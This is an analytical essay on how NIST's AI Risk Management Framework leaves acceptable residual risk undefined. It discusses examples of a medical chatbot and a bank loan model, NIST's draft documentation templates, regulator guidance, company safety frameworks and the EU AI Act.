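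The vendor has 200 clinics as customers, so it should expect about 800 cases of wrong medication advice a month, or about 4 per clinic. Each clinic compares only its own 4 cases with its tolerance, so only the vendor can see the total and judge whether it is too high.

It is also unclear how much evidence "demonstrated" requires. If the vendor found 4 cases in a single test of 10,000 conversations, a 95 percent confidence interval for the true rate would run from about 1 to 10 cases per 10,000. That is weak evidence that the rate is below 5. Finding 40 cases in 100,000 conversations would narrow the range to between about 3 and 5.4 per 10,000, which still extends slightly above the first clinic's limit of 5. NIST asks organizations to include measures of uncertainty in their testing but does not say how certain they have to be.

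The uncertainty continues after launch. In the Playbook's measurement guidance, NIST suggests defining acceptable limits for system performance and planning how to correct course if the system exceeds them. The first clinic might decide to switch off medication answers in any month with more than 5 wrong ones. Even if the true average is exactly 4, chance alone would push the count above 5 in about one month out of five. The clinic would have to decide whether to accept that many false alarms.

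### NIST's draft documentation templates

Public documentation may not give a clinic these figures. In July 2026, NIST published *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026), which contains basic and more detailed draft templates for documenting AI datasets and models. The basic templates do not mention residual risk and require only the field that identifies the dataset or model.

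Each of the detailed versions has a field for risk and impact analyses, and a provider that fills it in "should characterize known residual risks". In these drafts "should" marks a recommendation, so a provider can leave residual risks out and still claim to conform. "Known" also means that the provider need not speculate about risks it hasn't identified.

The rules for the field are stricter for datasets than for models. A dataset provider must fill it in if someone has publicly documented negative impacts and traced them to that dataset or a similar one, but for a model in the same position the field is only recommended. This seems backwards for the clinic, whose patients interact with something much closer to the model than to its training data.

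The templates also don't cover whole AI systems, which is a bigger problem for the clinic. Amironesei and Dunietz use "model" to mean only the architecture and parameters, which excludes guardrails that check a model's output. The vendor improved the chatbot by adding a filter and restricting access to records, neither of which is part of the model. In its model documentation, the vendor could accurately report the original 20 cases of wrong advice and 5 leaks without telling the clinic that 4 cases of wrong advice and 1 leak remain.

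Amironesei and Dunietz leave the documentation of whole systems to future work, explaining that practices for it are less mature. The Center for Democracy & Technology, a US digital rights group, disagrees with this exclusion. According to CADE's *The Center for Democracy & Technology calls for stronger system-level guidance*, the group argues that many of the most significant risks come from how components interact, and that several research frameworks for documenting systems already exist. The chatbot example supports the first point, since the remaining risk depends on how well the model, the filter and the nurse work together.

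The clinic will probably do better to request the figures through its contract. Amironesei and Dunietz expect customers to get more comprehensive documentation than the public, partly because public details can help attackers. The vendor could give clinics the number of wrong answers without disclosing which phrasings get past its filter.

NIST accepted comments on the draft until September 16, 2026 and described the next revision as "possibly final". It plans to then submit the templates to the US committee that takes part in international AI standards work. NIST will be one of many participants there, so the sentence on residual risks could still become a requirement or be removed.

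## The objection that acceptable risk is left undefined

A clinic that gets every figure it wants from a chatbot vendor must still decide whether the risk is low enough, and NIST leaves that decision to the clinic. Critics doubt that this approach can show a system is safe. They also doubt that the right people are deciding and that companies will set a limit at all.

### Whether following the framework shows that a system is safe enough

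Suppose a developer does everything in the AI RMF. One argument that it has still not shown its system to be safe enough goes as follows:

1. To show that a system is safe enough, a developer has to show that the risk is below a level there is good reason to accept.
2. NIST sets no such level. Under MEASURE 2.6, the developer compares the remaining risk with a tolerance it may have chosen itself.
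3. So a developer can follow the whole framework without showing that its system is safe enough.

NIST could accept this conclusion, because it offers the framework as guidance rather than a safety certificate. The dispute is over whether someone else should set the level of acceptable risk that the framework leaves undefined.

*Affirmative safety* (Wasil, Clymer and colleagues, 2024) argues that regulators should define acceptable risk by naming categories of risk from advanced AI and setting a maximum for each. Developers would then have to present evidence that they are below each maximum, so a lack of evidence of danger would not be enough. The paper's example limits are 1 in 100,000 for a major security risk from AI-enabled biological weapons, 1 in 10,000 for a widespread increase in discrimination and 1 in 1,000 for an unexpected economic shock.

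These numbers are only illustrations, but the biological weapons figure lacks a time period, which a usable limit would have to specify. If the limit applied to each developer each year, ten developers operating right at it for ten years would together create a risk of about 1 in 1,000. The total would be about 1 in 10,000 if the limit instead covered everything a developer ever does.

Wasil and colleagues compare their approach with nuclear safety, where designers have to show that they expect damage to a reactor's core less than once in 10,000 years. They also mention a limit on the risk of deaths from reactor accidents, which their footnote explains is 0.1 percent of certain other risks Americans face. If a person's yearly chance of dying in other accidents were 1 in 2,000, for example, a limit of this kind would let reactors add 1 in 2 million. The 0.1 percent limit is justified on the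 grounds that the added risk is tiny compared with risks people already live with, whereas the example limits for AI have no comparable derivation.

Harms vary by use, which gives NIST a good reason not to set a single limit. An error rate that is fine for film recommendations would be intolerable for medication advice. But this variation is a weak argument against limits on a few catastrophic risks. Wasil and colleagues want different limits for different categories, and only for advanced systems that pose risks to society as a whole, so their proposal would not cover the loan model.

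Measurement is a more serious problem. A developer that could run independent trials would need about 300,000 without a failure to be 95 percent confident that the failure rate was below 1 in 100,000. But nobody can run trials of a biological attack. Nuclear engineers can't run trials of meltdowns either, so they model them. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) describes how nuclear engineers trace forward from an initial failure to its possible consequences and backward from an accident to its possible causes, then estimate the probability of each step.

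AI developers could do the same, and Campos and colleagues suggest surveying experts about the steps that are hard to measure. An engineer can look up how often a pump fails, but a developer would have to guess how many people want to build a biological weapon, how much its model would help them and how often the police would catch them first. The resulting estimate might not reliably distinguish a risk of 1 in 100,000 from 1 in 1,000. Studying the model's internal workings may not help much yet. Wasil and colleagues wrote in 2024 that such research had not produced findings that would meaningfully strengthen an argument for safety.

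But weak measurement is also a problem for NIST's approach. A developer that can't tell whether its risk is below a regulator's limit can't tell whether it is below its own tolerance either. NIST mostly lets the developer choose what to do in the meantime, whereas Wasil and colleagues would make it wait until it has evidence that its risk is low enough. They strongly agree with NIST's stop clause, but want a regulator to decide whether a developer has managed its risks well enough to continue. For catastrophic risks they have the better argument, since a developer that guesses wrong may not be able to correct the mistake.

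### What one regulator adds

NIST can also reply that it doesn't leave everything to the organization, because it tells organizations to follow existing rules first. How much this helps depends on whether regulators have set any limits. A recent test is *Super Intelligence* (November 4, 2026), a bulletin from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. The bulletin announced a framework for examiners who review how banks use AI.

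The framework applies mainly to generative AI and to agents, which can take actions as well as produce answers. The model risk guidance that the OCC and the Federal Reserve issued in April excludes both, as American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* notes. So the new framework would matter most if the bank replaced its loan model with an agent that read and decided on applications.

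The OCC offers a method, which it calls illustrative, for sorting a bank's AI systems into risk tiers. It suggests classifying a system by the consequences of failure, how much authority the bank has given it and how closely people oversee it. Technical sophistication matters less, so a simple agent that can initiate payments could be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents.

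This would help the bank decide how tightly to control the agent but wouldn't require it to keep wrongful rejections below any particular level. The law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), reports that the OCC's framework contains no enforceable standards or requirements. A bank also doesn't have to define a separate risk appetite for AI. The OCC wants examiners to treat AI as changing existing risks, such as credit and compliance risk, which the bank should manage under its own risk management framework.

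So NIST refers the bank to its regulator, and the regulator refers the bank back to its own policies. That may be sensible for credit risk, because banks have long experience of setting limits on bad loans. But when the agent wrongly rejects a self-employed applicant, the bank loses some profit, and most of the harm falls outside the categories it is used to limiting.

Campos and colleagues give the example of the Federal Aviation Administration, which limits catastrophic aircraft failures to fewer than one per billion flight hours. This shows that regulators can set numerical limits on rare disasters, although one regulator's choice is little evidence of what others do. Until regulators set such limits for AI, an organization that follows NIST's advice to look for existing rules will often end up setting its own tolerance.

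### Accepting a risk for someone else

Under the AI RMF, an organization decides which residual risks to accept, but many of those risks fall on users and other affected people. A climber's consent is a good reason to let her risk a fall, because she is the one who might get hurt, but she can't accept the risk of a rockfall on behalf of the hikers below. A risk that the organization has accepted and properly documented may therefore still be unacceptable.

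van Lier, Marinucci and colleagues (2026), in *Acceptable Misalignment*, develop this distinction for robots that continue to learn after people start using them. They argue that designers can never fully align such robots with human values, so the useful question is which failures are acceptable. They note that NIST does not define "acceptable", and propose three conditions for residual risk:

- **It is limited.** Likelihood and severity both count, but so do the number and vulnerability of the people exposed, whether the harm is reversible, and whether small harms could add up to a large one.
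- **It is justified.** The people imposing the risk can defend it publicly, taking into account who bears it, who had the power to accept it and who can get protection or redress.
- **The assessment is open to revision.** Playground equipment that was once safe can burn children in hotter summers, and the judgment that it is safe has to change too.

The second condition draws on Behnam Taebi's distinction between social acceptance and ethical acceptability. People may put up with a technology because they know too little about it or have no realistic alternative. A bank that received no complaints about its loan model could not conclude that the model was fair, since rejected applicants rarely know how it treated anyone else.

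The conditions require more of the bank than NIST does. A wrongly rejected applicant can usually try another lender, which suggests that the harm is limited, but applicants could be shut out of credit if most lenders used the same model. The bank would also have to justify wrongly rejecting 13 percent of creditworthy self-employed borrowers, compared with 6 percent of creditworthy salaried borrowers. Faster processing benefits the bank and the people it approves, so it does little to justify the harm to the people it rejects.

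Still, van Lier and colleagues don't say whether the maximum gap should be 5 points or 10. They ask developers to reduce risks "as far as reasonably possible", which leaves much open to dispute. They also write that a low probability does not make a catastrophic or irreversible harm acceptable. Read strictly, that would rule out even a 1 in 100,000 limit on biological weapons risk, along with a great deal of existing technology. They more likely mean that a low probability is not enough by itself to make such a harm acceptable. A regulator could agree and still set a numerical limit, as long as it also considered who was exposed and explained its decision publicly.

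Objecting that the wrong party decides what risk is acceptable is easier than naming a better one. *Final Authority in AI Governance* (Wang, 2026) compares the company that supplies an AI model with the organization that deploys it, and concludes that the deployer should have the final say over specific actions. Its main reason is that deployers have local knowledge that suppliers lack. If a company's AI agent is about to send confidential documents to a law firm, the company knows whether it has approved that firm, but the model's supplier doesn't. The company will also face the legal and commercial consequences if the transfer goes wrong. Wang sees NIST as firmly supporting deployers' authority because its framework builds on each organization's own risk tolerance.

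Wang makes an exception for catastrophic risks. A supplier may notice dangerous capabilities that no customer could detect, so it can deserve a veto over releasing a model at all. That seems right, and it means the case for deployers applies much better to ordinary business decisions than to the risks that worry Wasil and colleagues.

Even for ordinary decisions, Wang's argument is mainly a reason not to let an AI company set a bank's lending limits, and it doesn't address the rejected applicant. One of Wang's criteria is that those who bear the consequences of a decision should have authority over it, which gives the applicant a claim to some authority too. The applicant's loss affects the bank only if the applicant can sue, complain effectively or cost it business. Federal lending law doesn't protect self-employed people as such, so an unfair gap between them and other applicants might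 cost the bank very little.

The bank could keep the final decision and still give applicants some influence. It could consult groups that represent self-employed people before choosing its maximum gap, publish that maximum, and have a loan officer review rejections on request. NIST encourages consultation and appeals, but a bank that consulted these groups and then kept the maximum it had planned would still be following the framework.

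### Whether companies set a tolerance at all

NIST's approach depends on organizations setting risk limits specific enough that people can tell when a system exceeds them. If organizations left to themselves usually set vague limits or none, systems managed under the framework will often have no effective limit on their risk.

Campos and colleagues reported in 2025 that no AI developer had explicitly set a risk tolerance in the sense they recommend, which is more demanding than NIST's. They define it as the total risk society will accept from AI systems, stated as a severity combined with a probability. One of their examples is a maximum 10 percent chance per year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. They think regulators should set such limits through democratic processes, and that developers should set and publish their own until regulators do. Without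 a stated limit, a developer's choice of safeguards determines how much risk it accepts, and outsiders can't easily see how much that is.

More detailed evidence comes from Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. They graded the policies that twelve companies had published on catastrophic risks from their most advanced models, using 65 weighted criteria. For each criterion they gave a score from 0 percent, for no mention, to 100 percent, for an exemplary commitment. Two researchers did the initial scoring and two more checked it for consistency. These were the results on risk tolerance:

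| Company | Setting a risk tolerance (overall) | Describing a tolerance in words |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | 22% | 75% |
| OpenAI | 16% | 50% |
| xAI | 13% | 50% |
| Magic | 9% | 25% |
| Anthropic, G42, Microsoft, Amazon | 7% each | 25% each |
| Google DeepMind | 4% | 10% |
| NVIDIA, Naver, Cohere | 3% each | 10% each |

The scoring method partly explains the very low overall scores. Describing a tolerance in words is worth only about 27 percent of the overall score. Most of the rest depends on giving probabilities, which hardly any company attempted, and on how the company arrived at its tolerance. Meta's 22 percent is therefore close to the maximum for a purely verbal description.

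OpenAI counts a harm as severe if it would kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or cost the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. Without a probability, this definition doesn't show whether the company would release a model with a 1 in 100 chance of causing such a harm, or only one with a 1 in a million chance. The companies also scored almost nothing for consulting the public or regulators about their risk tolerances, which worsens the problem of accepting risks for other people.

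Some policies tie the limit on acceptable risk to what competitors do. Google DeepMind's policy allows the company to consider how much risk a model adds relative to competitors' models when deciding whether to deploy it. Under the Anthropic policy that Stelling and colleagues graded, the company might lower its required safeguards if a competitor developed dangerous capabilities without equivalent protection. Each company's added risk could then look small while the total kept rising.

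This evidence bears only indirectly on the AI RMF. The policies are not applications of NIST's framework, and they concern catastrophic risks, which are much harder to quantify than a gap in loan rejections, so an ordinary bank might do better. Stelling and colleagues also graded only what companies had published, so a company with a strict internal limit could score badly. They graded Anthropic's May 2025 policy, which the company replaced in February 2026. The critics are also not independent of each other. Stelling and colleagues took their grading criteria from Campos and colleagues, and Siméon Campos is an author of both works and of Wasil and colleagues' proposal.

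A company that sets no risk tolerance is not following MAP 1.5, as NIST might answer, but a vague statement is enough to comply, and a company may have a legal reason to prefer one. Stelling and colleagues explain that California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for violating its own published safety framework. It is easier to prove that a company broke a promise to keep a risk below 1 in 10,000 than a promise to avoid "unacceptable" risk. Stelling and colleagues accept that detailed commitments can increase a company's liability, but regard this as the kind of accountability the policies should create.

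### The European duty to judge residual risk

The European Union's AI Act goes further than NIST on paper. Under Article 9(5), as van Lier and colleagues describe it, the provider of a high-risk AI system must ensure that the residual risk from each hazard, and the system's overall residual risk, "is judged acceptable". A provider therefore can't rely on the total alone. The judgment also covers reasonably foreseeable misuse. Because the test is whether the risk is acceptable, a provider shouldn't be able to meet it just by showing that its executives accepted the risk.

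But van Lier and colleagues point out that the Act does not fully settle the principles for making this judgment. A provider could set a generous internal tolerance and call its system's risk acceptable for falling within it. The European duty would then be little more than a compulsory version of MEASURE 2.6.

In *Acceptable Risks in Europe's Proposed AI Act* (2023), Henry Fraser and José-Miguel Bello y Villarino, two legal scholars whose work the Playbook cites, suggest a way to fill the gap. The European Commission's draft of the Act called for reducing risks "as far as possible", which they considered unworkable if read narrowly, since a provider can nearly always do a little more. They preferred the European Parliament's draft, which relied on what was reasonable, and they drew on negligence law and medical device regulation to explain what that would involve.

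Under negligence law, roughly, a party is at fault if it failed to take a precaution that was worth its cost. Suppose the bank could have a loan officer review applications from self-employed people for $40,000 a year, and that this would prevent 100 wrongful rejections costing the applicants $500 each. The review would save applicants $50,000, so the bank could not reasonably refuse to pay for it. If it prevented only 50 rejections, it would save them $25,000, and the bank would have a better case for leaving the gap. This calculation gives a dollar lost by an applicant the same weight as a dollar lost by the bank, which a bank setting its own tolerance might not do.

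Cost-benefit reasoning can still justify concentrating harm on a few people if everyone else gains enough. Fraser and Bello y Villarino therefore also want regulators to give detailed guidance or take part in judgments about acceptable risk, and they want affected people to have meaningful input. NIST already tells organizations to define a "reasonable" tolerance where no guidelines exist, so it could explain "reasonable" along these lines without setting a single numerical limit.
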